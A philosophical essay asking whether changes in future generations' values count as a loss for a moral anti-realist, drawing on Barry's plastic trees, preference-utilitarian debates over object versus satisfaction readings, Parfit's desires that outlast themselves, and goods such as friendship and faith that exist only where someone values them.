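# Must Descendants Share Our Values, or Only Bring About What We Value?

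## Why value change looks like a loss if there is no independent moral standard

People value many things for their own sake, including welfare, beauty and knowledge. These values change over time, and philosophers disagree about how people alive now should regard future changes. People who believe in moral truths can hope that later generations will get closer to them. Without that belief, people seem able to judge future values only by what they care about now, and by that standard any change can look like a change for the worse.

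The political philosopher Brian Barry imagined a later society whose members stroll on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing, and are content. Barry thought that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" who did not miss the real things. In Zwarthoed's version, from *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, plants and animals have died out because of what earlier generations did. People are at least as well off as the Western middle class is today, their preferences are as well satisfied as before, and technology holds soil and absorbs carbon as plants once did. Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, calls this the "Horrible World" and adds that its citizens live under otherwise just institutions and have an adequate choice of lives. Suppose also, going beyond Barry, that these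 people are devoted to astroturf. They compare weaves, keep archives of discontinued grades and travel long distances to see a well-laid pitch, all of which most people now would find dull.

That world has lost both the trees and the caring about them. The object of a value is what the value is about, here the existence of forests and birds. Holding a value is caring about its object for its own sake. Either can survive without the other. The astroturf enthusiasts might have left the forests standing because the ground was too steep for pitches, and a nation of forest lovers might lose every tree to a blight. Barry's remark is about people who do not miss the trees, so at least part of his horror is at the missing attitude, though many readers will probably mind the missing trees more. Because the story removes both at once, we can learn little from it about which of them matters.

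### Value drift and moral anti-realism

Value drift is a change over generations, good or bad, in what people care about for its own sake. The philosopher Regina Rini points out that temperance was a moral crusade in America a century ago and has almost disappeared, and that majority views of interracial and same-sex relationships have reversed within living memory. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) adds that chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s, and that birth outside marriage, once a grave matter in England, now arguably has none. It also cites a value that has gained importance, sustainability, which hardly anyone had clearly articulated before the last decades of the twentieth century.

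Moral attitudes change a good deal, but it is less clear how many of these changes are drift in the strict sense, meaning changes in what people care about for its own sake. People can also change their moral opinions because their beliefs about the facts have changed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good, gives the example of two people who disagree over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. Those who gave up on temperance may likewise have cared as much as ever about drinkers and their families, but stopped believing that a ban would help them. Valuing sustainability might be an old concern for one's grandchildren applied to new circumstances, although Hopster doubts that sustainability reduces to any of the goods on the usual philosophical lists, such as pleasure, knowledge,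 friendship and beauty.

Our descendants are whoever comes after us and shapes what happens, whether human, altered human or artificial. Their values may have drifted from ours.

Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral truths hold independently of what anyone values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but whose price of $1,000 depends on what people think it is worth. Anti-realists deny that moral facts are like the diamond's composition. Subjectivists hold that the attitudes of the person judging make moral claims true. On the simplest version, which Forethought describes, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a moral fact.

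Anti-realism does not imply that all values are equally good, because that judgment would also require a neutral standpoint, which the anti-realist does not have. An anti-realist who loves forests can consistently and sincerely say that a future full of forests is better than one full of astroturf.

The anti-realist appears to lose a reassurance that the realist has. A realist can wonder whether descendants with strange values have learned something. On the simplest subjectivism, as Forethought observes, society converging on the "accurate" moral view would just mean converging on your own current preferences. Past moral progress offers little reassurance either, because modern people judge earlier values by modern ones, and by that standard it is trivial that values have improved. If history had gone differently, the people living now could have said the same about their own values.

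Judging a future by present lights means judging it by present values, the things people now care about for their own sake, whatever the inhabitants of that future may want. Barry saw two difficulties with letting present people decide what counts as a good life for later ones. Present people disagree among themselves, and Barry thought it would be "presumptuous" and unfair to pre-empt the choices of people not yet born. Rini has related worries about using technology to shape the morality of later generations, namely that present attitudes may reflect the interests of those who hold power and that later people might rightly resent the interference.

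Barry's second difficulty and Rini's worries are about what people may do to their descendants. Someone can rank one future above another without claiming any right to impose it, so this section assumes that people may use present values to judge the future.

Forethought notes that present people's preferences differ widely, partly because each person wants things for himself or herself in particular. "Present values" is therefore a simplification. It can mean the values most people now share, or each reader can substitute his or her own values and run the argument again. The second option is awkward for anyone inclined to see a loss wherever values differ, since most of one's contemporaries already care about somewhat different things. People who love birdwatching do not usually think it a catastrophe that their neighbours prefer basketball.

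### The argument and its two routes

The case for regarding every drift as a loss can be put in four steps:

1. The only standard available for judging the future is present values.
2. After value drift, descendants aim at other things.
3. People who aim at other things bring about less of what present values rank highly.
4. So every value drift is a loss, by present lights.

Anti-realism is the reason for accepting premise (1). Premise (2) follows from the definition of drift, assuming that people act on what they care about. The argument depends mainly on premise (3), which is a causal claim about what people with certain aims will produce.

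Forethought offers some support for (3). If only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a society to land in that range without anyone aiming at it, unless something else were steering society there. The coincidence would be greater still if value is fragile, meaning that a small difference in values, strongly pursued, can remove almost all worth from the result. But this reasoning only works if the target is narrow. The survival of some old forests is a broad target, which descendants could hit through indifference or because they wanted clean water, whereas putting every valley to its best possible use is a narrow one. How far (3) is true therefore depends a great deal on how narrow the targets set by present values are, and the fact that those values are ours doesn't settle that.

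A second route to the same conclusion drops (3) and puts a different premise in its place:

- (3*) Present people also want their descendants to hold the same values, and by present lights a future in which they do not is worse for that reason.

On this view, it makes no difference how capable or well-meaning the descendants are. They might keep every forest perfectly healthy, but something would still be missing if none of them cared about forests. Barry's reaction to people who do not miss real birds seems to be partly of this sort.

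The obvious place to look for a defence of (3*) is *The Afterlife*, Scheffler's (2012) lectures on how much people's present concerns depend on assuming that humanity will outlive them. Scheffler finds something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. This connection is plausible but not enough to establish (3*), because wanting an object to last does not require wanting people's attitudes towards it to last. Someone could want a forest to survive without wanting people to keep loving forests.

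The two routes need different evidence. We would test (3) by looking at how people behave and what their pursuits leave behind, and (3*) by looking at what people now want, including whether they would still want it after separating it from their concern for the forests themselves.

### Why the first premise is not enough

Claim (1) does not imply (4) by itself. Even if we judge the future by our own values, those values need not require our descendants to share them, because where a standard comes from does not determine what it requires. A judge at a dog show applies the judge's own standard, but can score the dogs without considering whether their owners agree with it.

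Sinclair's *Free Thinking for Expressivists* (2008) makes the corresponding point about moral judgement. Expressivism implies that people would make different moral judgements if their attitudes changed, but not that the new judgements would be as apt as the old ones. Suppose a man who disapproves of torture because it causes pain comes to approve of it and calls it right. By his earlier standard, his new judgement is mistaken because torture still causes pain. Similarly, a future society in which people are cruel and see nothing wrong with it is bad by present standards because of what the victims suffer. If people in another future had forgotten every present moral conviction but nobody suffered, present disapproval of suffering would give no reason to judge that future worse.

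*Quasi-Dependence* (Berker 2020) identifies a gap in the expressivist position. Simon Blackburn, the leading defender of the view, denies that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it. He treats the claim he denies as equivalent to the conditional that if we did not disapprove of kicking dogs, it would not be wrong. Berker replies that "because" means more than that. Suppose an act is required exactly when it maximises happiness. Then if it did not maximise happiness it would not be required, and if it were not required it would not maximise happiness. But the act is required because it maximises happiness, and not the other way round. Blackburn's followers have explained the conditional but still need an account of "because". Berker proposes one and then raises a problem for it. Expressivists do need such an account, but that does little to support the step from (1) to (4). Judging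 a future in which values have drifted mostly requires the conditional, since the question is whether kicking dogs would still be bad, by our present standards, if nobody minded it. An expressivist can answer that it would.

A subjectivist who keeps to (1) judges every possible future by the preferences people have now, even futures whose inhabitants prefer something else. Whether an unloved forest counts for anything then depends on what present people prefer. Some want forests to exist whether or not anybody cares about them, while others want only that people get whatever they happen to want, and this difference greatly affects whether drift looks like a loss. Subjectivism can also suggest that worth behaves like the price of the diamond, which would collapse if everyone stopped wanting diamonds, and perhaps an unloved forest would be worthless in the same way. But this version abandons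 (1), because it lets the attitudes of later people fix the value of later things. It also removes the loss, because the astroturf would be worth as much to its admirers as forests are to theirs.

The philosophers Schwenkenbecher and Rubin ask whether people who value nature for its own sake have good reason to favour one view of morality's foundations over another. If Sinclair is right, an expressivist can value a forest for its own sake, even one that nobody will ever visit or miss, though moral realism can seem the natural choice for people who value nature this way.

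### Two baselines

Calling drift a loss also requires a baseline, which is a future to compare with the one after drift. Two obvious candidates are the best attainable future and the future that would have come without the drift.

The second baseline is closer to what people ordinarily mean by loss, and to how philosophers usually think about harm. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh says that the dominant accounts hold that an event harms a person only if that person would have been better off without it. Wingårdh criticizes these accounts, and they concern harm to individuals, so they cannot settle which baseline to use for whole futures. But they show how natural it is to ask what would have happened otherwise.

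Clark illustrates the difference with an example. A reasonably just society has a forest of 100 acres, which some of its citizens need for the lives they want to lead. One year the citizens vote to clear an acre for a basketball factory, the next year another acre for a museum, and eventually only 50 acres remain. This can happen without anyone's values changing, because each decision to build is more or less permanent, while a decision to conserve can be overturned at the next vote. We can change the example so that the citizens lose interest early on in forests, basketball and museums, and stop clearing land at 80 acres. For someone today who cares only about the size of the forest, and who thinks all 100 acres could have been saved, this future is 20 acres worse than the best attainable and 30 acres better than what would have happened otherwise.

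More generally, let V(*x*) be how highly a future *x* ranks by present values. Let *b* be the best attainable future, *n* the future without drift, and *d* the future with it. Since nothing attainable ranks above *b*, V(*b*) is at least as great as V(*n*). So if *d* is worse than *n*, it is also worse than *b*, but it can be worse than *b* and still better than *n*. If the baseline is *n*, (4) is a bold claim about every drift, and a single counterexample would refute it. The claim is much easier to defend and much less alarming if the baseline is *b*, because nearly every future falls short of the best one, including nearly every future in which values stay the same.

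Forethought's argument about narrow targets uses the more demanding baseline, a "mostly-great" future that captures most of the value that could be achieved. One of its authors puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5 to 10 per cent of what it might be. Against that baseline, a society that kept present values could easily fail too, through war, bad institutions or the slow clearing of land. To show that drift makes things worse, one has to compare that society with one whose values drifted. The improbability of hitting a narrow target by accident does not establish which of the two would do better.

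A similar check applies to the second route. If present people want their descendants to share their values, the citizens' indifference to forests is a loss whichever baseline we use. But someone who regrets this indifference might still prefer the 80 acres.

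## What a value is about, as opposed to its being held or satisfied

Suppose someone wants the rain forest to survive, and it does. Two good things have happened, since the forest still exists and the person has got what they wanted. People seldom ask which of these was the good one, because the forest's survival also fulfils the wish for as long as someone has it. Once later generations stop caring about rain forests, one can happen without the other. The forest might survive although nobody wants it to, or disappear while everyone still gets what they want.

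In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) took opposite sides on this question as it applies to preference utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much value as possible and holds that value depends on everyone's preferences. Only preferences for things wanted for their own sake count, and on some versions only those that would survive full information and careful thought. Österberg defended the satisfaction reading, on which the good thing is that people get what they want, whatever that is. In *Värde grundat på preferens*, Rabinowicz (1996) restated the case for the object reading, on which the good thing is what people want, such as the survival of a forest. Rabinowicz thinks that if preference utilitarianism is reasonable at all, it is more reasonable on the object reading.

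Suppose someone wants to understand the theory of relativity out of curiosity, and the matter concerns nobody else. On the object reading, understanding the theory is good, which is what this person wants. The satisfaction reading says the only good thing is that the wish comes true, and the person may not care about that. Rabinowicz thinks when a choice concerns only one thoughtful and well-informed person, the goods a moral theory recognises ought to match that person's own aims.

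Rabinowicz also adapts Joseph Butler's eighteenth-century argument against hedonism. If people wanted nothing except to have their wants fulfilled, they would have no wants to fulfil. The satisfaction reading therefore works only if people care about forests and physics for their own sakes, even though, on that reading, neither is good for its own sake. This is awkward but probably doesn't refute the reading, since people achieve many aims better by pursuing something else. It is harder to explain why getting what people want would be valuable if everything they want is worthless. Österberg's side can say that getting what they want is good for them. Rabinowicz accepts that this may be one good among many, but finds it hard to understand how it could be the only one.

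The same choice arises in theories about what makes a single person's life go well. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, takes the object side, borrowing the example of Ronnie, who wants to dance at a party. Ronnie is attracted to the dancing, and hardly ever to the more complicated combination of wanting to dance and dancing. The desire explains why dancing is good for Ronnie, but it isn't part of what is good. Van Weelden concedes that the two views may never differ on how well off anyone is, because both imply the same gain each time a desire is satisfied.

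Given this concession, the object reading would rank futures just as the satisfaction reading does if people's wishes in each period decided what was good in that period. The rankings differ only because Rabinowicz adds a rule about whose preferences set the standard.

### Spectators and participants

Rabinowicz and Österberg trace their two readings to two pictures of an impartial moral judge, the spectator and the participant. The spectator sets aside personal concerns and wishes everyone well from the outside. One can wish people well without wanting what they want, as when one hopes a friend's stamp auction succeeds without caring about stamps. Rabinowicz and Österberg therefore think the spectator comes to value people's getting what they want. The participant enters into each person's point of view in turn and adopts that person's preferences, so if someone wants the forest to survive,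 the participant comes to want that too. Rabinowicz connects the participant with David Hume's account of sympathy and the spectator, with some admitted simplification, with Kant.

McNaughton and Garrard (1996) find the step from the participant reading to the object reading plausible, though they point out that Hume's sympathy might only require sharing other people's feelings. They reject the step from the spectator reading to the satisfaction reading. A judge who sets aside their own concerns still needs some way to decide what to value. And if detachment removes any reason to care about forests, it would seem to remove any reason to care that people get the forests they want.

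The satisfaction reading may have a simpler origin. Utilitarians generally believe that only welfare matters, and some of them believe that people fare well by getting what they want. This seems right, and it also explains why many people are drawn to both readings, since they care about other people and about forests.

### Fixing the standard by actual preferences

Rabinowicz's rule about whose preferences count answers a common complaint against preference utilitarians. Critics say that they seem to agree with common sense that untouched nature, beauty, freedom and knowledge are valuable, but only because people happen to want these things. If everyone were indifferent to nature, the complaint goes, its richness would be worth nothing. Rabinowicz replies that this confuses the preferences people *would have in* an imagined situation with the preferences they *actually have about* it.

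People in our world may want the rain forest to survive even in a world where nobody cares about it. If they would still want this after careful thought, the object reading counts the forest's survival there as good, although it fulfils no wish of that world's inhabitants.

Let V(*x*, *s*) be how highly situation *x* ranks by the preferences people have in situation *s*. Under a floating standard, we judge each situation by the preferences of the people in it, so *x* scores V(*x*, *x*). Under a fixed standard, we judge every situation by the preferences people have in the actual situation *a*, so *x* scores V(*x*, *a*). If *u* is the world of the unloved forest, the forest adds nothing to V(*u*, *u*) but may add a great deal to V(*u*, *a*).

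Philosophers call this way of fixing a standard rigid, and Rabinowicz explains it with an analogy from Krister Bykvist. An umbrella is one metre long, and convention fixes the length of a metre by some outside standard, such as the standard metre in Paris. If that standard had been longer, people would have said that the umbrella was shorter than a metre, but its length would have been the same, and by our measure it would still have been a metre long. We use the length our convention picks out to measure things everywhere, including in imagined worlds with other conventions. Similarly, actual preferences pick out certain things as good, and those things stay good in worlds where people prefer something else.

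Sven Danielsson objected that value which stays the same when preferences change does not seem to depend on preferences. Rabinowicz partly concedes the point by making value relative to a set of preferences, *s*. In V(*x*, *s*), *s* can vary, which gives the dependence Danielsson asks for. Once *s* is fixed, the same standard applies to every world. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, does not see how anyone could show that what is valuable stays the same when preferences change. If value is relative in this way, nobody has to show it. It is true both that the forest ranks high by our preferences and that it ranks low by the preferences of those who are indifferent to it.

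The drawback is that those who are indifferent can judge our world by a standard based on their own preferences, and nothing in the procedure favours our standard over theirs. Anti-realists accepted this when they gave up the idea of a neutral standpoint.

Applying the rule to descendants requires a step beyond the rain forest case, because the people in that case are merely possible, while some descendants will really exist. Rabinowicz defends ignoring the preferences of merely possible people by pointing out that nobody is distressed by the horrors of merely possible worlds, so we have no reason to defer to preferences that no one has. But if actual descendants come to love astroturf, their love will be an actual preference, only a later one, and a participant who takes over everybody's actual preferences would apparently have to take over theirs too. To keep the standard fixed through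 value drift, we have to base it on preferences that are present as well as actual. The claim that we can judge the future only by present values does this, but Rabinowicz's argument does not support that claim.

### Whether the object reading is utilitarian

Several commentators thought that the object reading was no longer utilitarian. According to van Roojen (1996), the problem arises when people in some situation do not want what we actually want. On the satisfaction reading, we should give them what they want, whereas on the object reading we should bring about what we want, which could be decidedly anti-utilitarian. McNaughton and Garrard add that on the object reading preferences determine what is valuable, but neither the preferences nor their satisfaction is part of what is valuable. If people now preferred a world without sentient beings, that world would count as good even though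 it would contain no one who could benefit.

Torbjörn Tännsjö argued that the object reading combines an objective list with a preference-based metaethics. An objective list names things that are good whether or not the people concerned want them. According to the metaethics, things get onto the list because people prefer them. Rabinowicz replies that the boundary between metaethics and theories of what is good is not sharp, and that people who discuss preference utilitarianism have often had something like the object reading in mind. The critics' case seems stronger, because even if the boundary is blurred, preferences play quite different roles in the two readings, as McNaughton and Garrard say.

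An anti-realist who is not a utilitarian can concede the point, having never claimed that only welfare matters, and may even welcome Tännsjö's description. The list identifies what is good, including forests and knowledge, and a separate theory explains that these things are on it because of what people care about. Sinclair's expressivist separates the two in much the same way. Such an anti-realist can also accept the word "objective", since it means only that the goods on the list do not depend on the attitudes of those who live among them. Most people don't prefer the world without sentient beings, and it ranks high only for those who do.

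Van Roojen has another argument, which does not rely on utilitarianism. Suppose we count only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned properly. If everybody, actual or merely possible, would then agree, we need not restrict attention to actual people. If they would still disagree, we have no grounds for thinking that the actual people are right, and we should be relativists. An anti-realist can accept that disagreement would lead to relativism without giving up their position, because Rabinowicz's reply to Danielsson is already a form of relativism, and how a future ranks by present values is a question relative to those values.

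Rønnow-Rasmussen raises a more practical difficulty, which is how to add up value when the valuable things are of different kinds. Satisfied preferences are at least all one kind of thing, while forests, knowledge and beauty are several. We can make some comparisons using one person's preferences, since someone who would give up a museum to save a forest has ranked the two. But people with different preferences may have no common ranking, and then we can't rank some pairs of futures by present values taken together.

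### Plastic trees

In 1973 Martin Krieger asked what was wrong with plastic trees and answered, "My guess is that there is very little wrong with them." He claimed that they could give most people the *feeling* of experiencing nature. Zwarthoed notes that some readers took him to be drawing out what preference utilitarianism implies, while others thought he was reducing it to absurdity. But giving people that feeling is different from satisfying their preferences. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, defines a preference as satisfied if and only if what the person prefers is the case, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything. So somebody who wants a real forest and mistakes a plastic one for it has an unsatisfied preference.

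Barry's later wording, that people "might learn to find satisfaction in totally artificial landscapes", could also describe a feeling. But the people Barry imagines do not miss real trees, and Zwarthoed thinks their preferences have adapted to their surroundings. Some psychologists think humans have an inborn attraction to living things, which would make such adaptation less likely, but Zwarthoed reports that the evidence so far better supports inborn fears of animals and plants.

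Suppose, then, that present people want forests to exist for their own sake, whether or not anyone later cares about them, and leave aside every other effect of trees. The two readings give these verdicts, with the satisfaction reading applied to the descendants' own wishes:

| | Descendants want forests | Descendants want plastic trees |
|---|---|---|
| **Forests survive** | Object reading: good. Satisfaction reading: good. | Object reading: good. Satisfaction reading: bad. |
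| **Plastic trees replace them** | Object reading: bad. Satisfaction reading: bad. | Object reading: bad. Satisfaction reading: good. |

On the object reading, all that matters is whether the forests survive. On the satisfaction reading, all that matters is whether people have the landscape they want. If people come to want plastic trees instead of forests and the landscape stays the same, there is no loss or gain on the object reading. On the satisfaction reading, there is a loss if the forests have survived and a gain if plastic trees have already replaced them. So neither reading supports the claim that every drift in values is a loss. On the object reading, drift does harm only if people who want plastic trees are more likely to end up with them, which is a causal question. On the satisfaction reading, if the forests have survived, the loss could be reversed by cutting them down.

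Neither reading accounts for Barry's horror at people who do not miss real trees. The trees are gone in both cells of the bottom row, so the object reading ranks the cells equally, while the satisfaction reading favours the contented people over the ones who grieve. To share Barry's horror, one has to care about what descendants care about. The object reading can include this as a second wish, because an attitude can itself be the object of a value.

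It also allows for a wish that descendants get what they want. Suppose present people rank futures by *pF* + *qM*, where *p* and *q* are positive weights, *F* is 1 if forests survive and 0 if not, and *M* is 1 if descendants have the kind of trees they want and 0 if not. Forests with people who want them score *p* + *q*. Forests with people who want plastic trees score *p*, plastic trees with people who want them score *q*, and plastic trees with people who want forests score 0. Drift that leaves the forests standing now lowers the score by *q*. Replacing the forests to suit the new taste would add *q* but subtract *p*, so anyone who gives forests the greater weight would rather keep them and disappoint the descendants.

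The table's verdicts for the satisfaction reading leave out present people's wishes, which a defender of that reading might want to include. If our wish for forests still counts after we are dead, the bottom right cell contains some frustration. Rønnow-Rasmussen examines what happens when past preferences about a later time count as much as present ones. Tom does not care whether he sells a house he has inherited. His sister once strongly opposed selling it but now mildly favours it. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house to satisfy a wish his sister has given up. In a more extreme case, the choice is between a world of living beings who have the pleasures they wanted and a world where everyone has died but the things they wanted remain. If the dead wanted those things strongly enough, we should choose the second. Few people who favour the satisfaction reading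 out of concern for people's welfare will accept this. But if they leave past wishes out, they have no grounds for objecting to descendants who love plastic.

Leaving them out creates another problem for the reading, because changing what people want is often easier than giving them what they want. Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates very strong preferences for whatever happens to be the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes people strongly want it to be even. The machine produces as much satisfaction as the existing population can have, yet most people would not want to use it on themselves. Barry's society could be a slow version of this machine that changes preferences through habit and upbringing.

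Zinke does not conclude that changing preferences is always wrong. If your daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, it may be kind to interest her in painting. Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy existing preferences where possible and change them only where it is not, but doubts that preference utilitarianism can justify this priority. The rule would condemn felling forests and then teaching children to like plastic. It would allow the teaching if the trees were already gone for good, as in Zwarthoed's version of the story. Someone who accepts the object reading could agree, since no trees would be lost as a result of the teaching.

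Barry chose neither reading. Zwarthoed describes how he moved from satisfying future people's preferences, to securing them a good life as present people conceive it, and finally to leaving them the opportunity to live good lives as they themselves conceive them. According to *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, a teaching outline of Barry's essay, he also required that later generations be able to live in a world where nature is not wholly subordinate to consumer satisfaction. This requirement keeps forests available to people who might want them, but leaves open whether a forest is worth anything if nobody ever wants it.

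### Desires that outlast themselves

The table was based on the assumption that present people want forests to exist even if nobody later cares about them. Whether they do depends on what exactly they desire, and Parfit (1984) drew the distinction needed to answer this in *Reasons and Persons*. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want them fulfilled only if we still have them at the time. If I now want to swim when the moon rises, I may want this only if I still feel like swimming then. If the wish has faded by moonrise, I lose nothing by staying on the beach. Parfit thinks that many desires are like this when we want them fulfilled for the satisfaction it will bring, or to avoid distress, because a desire we no longer have can't bring either.

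Other desires do not depend on their own survival in this way. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her life's ambitions and her hopes and fears about them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that the desire will not last. He wants her to succeed even if he has forgotten her by then. Desires about what happens after one's own death are a clearer example. Someone who expects death to be the end cannot want something to happen afterwards only on condition that they still want it then.

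In Parfit's main example, a man works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for its preservation. His two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. Before this happened, he could have asked himself, "Do I want this even if I stop wanting it?" He would have answered yes.

Parfit himself wanted to find out whether the man still has a reason to pay. The question was awkward for philosophers who hold that people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils their desires over their whole lives. Parfit gives an example from his own life. From the age of 7 to 24 he wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. Most people would find it hard to believe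 that he now has a strong reason to write poems.

Unconditional desires still have a bearing on the future once they have gone. Parfit's doubt concerns what the older man has reason to do, not how the younger man ranks the possible futures, and the younger man ranks a future with poems higher. Likewise, descendants who have lost interest in forests may have no reason of their own to keep them, but we, who care about forests, can still rank a future with forests higher.

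Parfit takes up Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Should he give any weight now to what he will value later? He might be so convinced that those future values are worthless that he gives them none. Or he might treat both sets of values as preferences under a higher principle, "Live in the life-style of your choice", and make sure he can still choose a respectable life later. He would then avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. This second policy resembles Barry's wish to leave later generations their options.

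Parfit argues that a rational agent must give priority to the values he now accepts, because it would be irrational to give equal weight to values he now thinks worthless. This supplies the priority of the present that Rabinowicz's argument lacked. But Parfit assumes that values can be better or worse justified, and an anti-realist has to put the point differently. The young man ranks lives by his present values, so if he gave equal weight to values he despises, he would be ranking lives by a standard he does not accept.

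Even so, the young man can judge his whole life by his present values and want a quiet middle age rather than one full of sex and danger. He still has to ask the test question about each item on his list. It is hard to believe that he wants his older self to have sex that the older self does not want, or to go climbing in dread. Those desires are probably like the moonlit swim. If he also wants never to betray a friend for status, he presumably wants this whatever he later thinks of status.

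### From one's later self to other people

Parfit offers some reason to apply the same test to descendants' indifference as to one's own later indifference. He argues that "I" and "now" deserve the same treatment, so if a person may rationally ignore desires because they belong to someone else, the person may also ignore desires because they belong to another time. Conversely, someone who thinks it arrogant to assume that his present values are the best justified ones might give equal weight to the values he will hold in twenty years. But the same modesty would require him to give weight to the values of everybody who is as likely to be right, and it would be arbitrary to stop at the limits of his own life. An anti-realist who thinks there is nothing here to be right about will find this argument less forceful, but can accept the parallel. If the young man may judge his middle age by the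 values he has now, it would be odd to forbid him to judge his great-grandchildren's world by them.

The content of desires carries over less neatly, because a desire can be independent of one person's attitudes and depend on another's. Parfit's wish for the stranger on the train does not depend on his continuing to wish it. But suppose the stranger hopes to become a judge, and a year later decides she would rather keep bees. Parfit would hardly want her to become a judge anyway. His wish was for her sake, and it seems to depend on her still having that ambition. Many wishes on behalf of descendants are probably like this. Parents who hope their children will have music usually do so on the assumption that the children will like it.

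The test question has to change for descendants, because someone who asks "do I want this even if I cease to want it?" imagines only that they themselves have stopped caring. The man who wanted Venice saved even if he lost interest in it may have assumed that other people would still love the city. To find out what he wants for a world whose values have changed, he has to ask whether he would want Venice saved even if nobody then cared about it.

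People may find it hard to tell whether they value a forest that nobody loves. When they picture one, they tend to picture a lovely place, and may be enjoying a view that, by hypothesis, nobody there enjoys. On the object reading, they can rightly judge the unloved forest by a love they feel now, since that is how the standard works. But they may mistake a wish for someone to see the forest for a wish that it exist. Some will still value the forest after separating the two wishes, and for them it keeps its full worth even among lovers of plastic. Others will find that they wanted Venice to survive so that people could go on walking through it and marvelling, and that a perfectly preserved Venice that everyone ignored would give them very little of what they wanted.

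## Goods that exist only where someone values them

Friendship is a good that needs a valuer, meaning that it exists only where someone has a certain attitude. It consists partly of the friends' care for each other and ends once both stop caring, whereas a perfectly preserved Venice would still have its canals and palaces even if everyone ignored it. Descendants therefore cannot bring about friendship without having the attitudes that are part of it.

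Goods of this kind seem to be the best evidence that value drift is a loss. People with other values might still leave the forests standing, depending on what those values cause them to do. But people who care about nobody cannot have friends, because caring is part of friendship. Still, the attitude that a good contains is often different from valuing that good. Friends care about each other, but many of them have never thought about friendship. So for each good, we have to ask which attitude it needs and how many people must have it.

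### Friendship and kindness

Two of the astroturf enthusiasts could be devoted friends. Each enjoys the other's company, wants the other to do well, and would leave a pitch half laid to visit the other in hospital. They would still be friends even though both might say that friendship is overrated and that turf matters more. A lonely person, by contrast, can value friendship above everything and have no friends. Each friend presumably has to give the other some priority over turf, since we would doubt the friendship if both always put turf first. But they don't need to rank friendship against other goods as we do, or to value friendship in general.

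The philosopher G. E. Moore had a more demanding view. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he counts personal affection among the greatest goods and describes it as appreciating another person's admirable qualities, which consist largely in that person's own appreciation of beautiful things. If Moore is right, a friendship between people who admire each other's taste in turf may be worth little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* finds this picture of love "curiously restricted". It leaves out wanting the other person to be happy, and implies that we should replace a friend with anyone who has slightly better qualities. On the fuller account the entry prefers, friends must care about each other's happiness, knowledge and achievements, and their taste in landscapes matters much less.

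The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Practice of Value* (2001) that intimate friendship takes more than feeling and goodwill, because society shapes both the emotion and the actions that suit it. Descendants might therefore have forms of friendship that we would barely recognise. In a review of Raz's book *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Harcourt (2002) says that a local type of relationship may be an instance of the more abstract value of friendship, but that this isn't all that makes it valuable. If so, a change in the form of friendship would preserve much of what people value now and lose whatever was special to the old form.

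Kindness requires more sharing of values than friendship does. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Hurka (2010) borrows Henry Sidgwick's example of a prosecutor who brings a case out of malice. The prosecution may be right, because it protects the public, but the motive is vicious. Similarly, descendants might cure every disease only because healthy people lay more turf. Their hospitals would be excellent, but the descendants would not be kind, because kind people want others to fare well for its own sake. Kind descendants would therefore share one of the main values of present people, the welfare of others. Respect also depends on motive, since someone who leaves the neighbours alone only for fear of the police does not respect those neighbours.

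Even so, kind descendants would not need to share our opinions about kindness. Hurka notes that someone can want knowledge out of curiosity, without thinking of it as good, and people can want a child's pain to stop in the same unreflective way. Their concern would not have to match ours exactly, either. Hurka thinks ideally we care about things in proportion to their value, but that caring only four times as much about a pain that is five times worse is a slight shortfall and not a vice.

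### Faith

Faith is the good for which sharing matters most directly, because a believer who wants her great-grandchildren to love God wants them to have the same attitude she has, and no other will do. But if God exists, the God she loves would still exist if they lost their faith. Sidgwick remarked that theologians generally recoil from the idea that human worship makes God's existence any better.

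People who think there is no God may rank the same change differently. Moore held that admiring something is better if we correctly believe it exists and worse if we falsely believe it does. He suggested that if there is no Kingdom of Heaven, contemplating it as poetry would be better than believing in it. On this view, descendants who kept the hymns but stopped believing in God would have gained something. So people today can agree about what faith would be worth if it were true and still disagree about whether its disappearance would be a loss.

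### Chess, opera and other practices

Playing chess requires trying to win, if only for the length of the game. A musical tradition needs teachers, players and listeners who think it worth their time. Raz calls the goods of such activities cultural values. Good operas and good laws generally exist only where people know something about what makes them good and pursue it.

Raz sets loose conditions for sustaining such a value. In a *sustaining practice*, people behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, because they believe that doing so is worthwhile. They may understand the value only dimly, or mistake it for something that has no value. On this definition, descendants who rehearsed string quartets because they believed the music calmed the dead could sustain the value of string quartets, even though they were mistaken about what made the music good.

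Raz also thinks a value outlasts the practice that created it. The practices behind Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, but its forms of excellence still exist, and people can learn about them from records, or forget them and discover them again. If everyone lost interest in chess, nobody would play another brilliant game, but the rule books and records of old games might remain for anyone who became curious. This loss would be real, but easier to reverse than the death of a forest.

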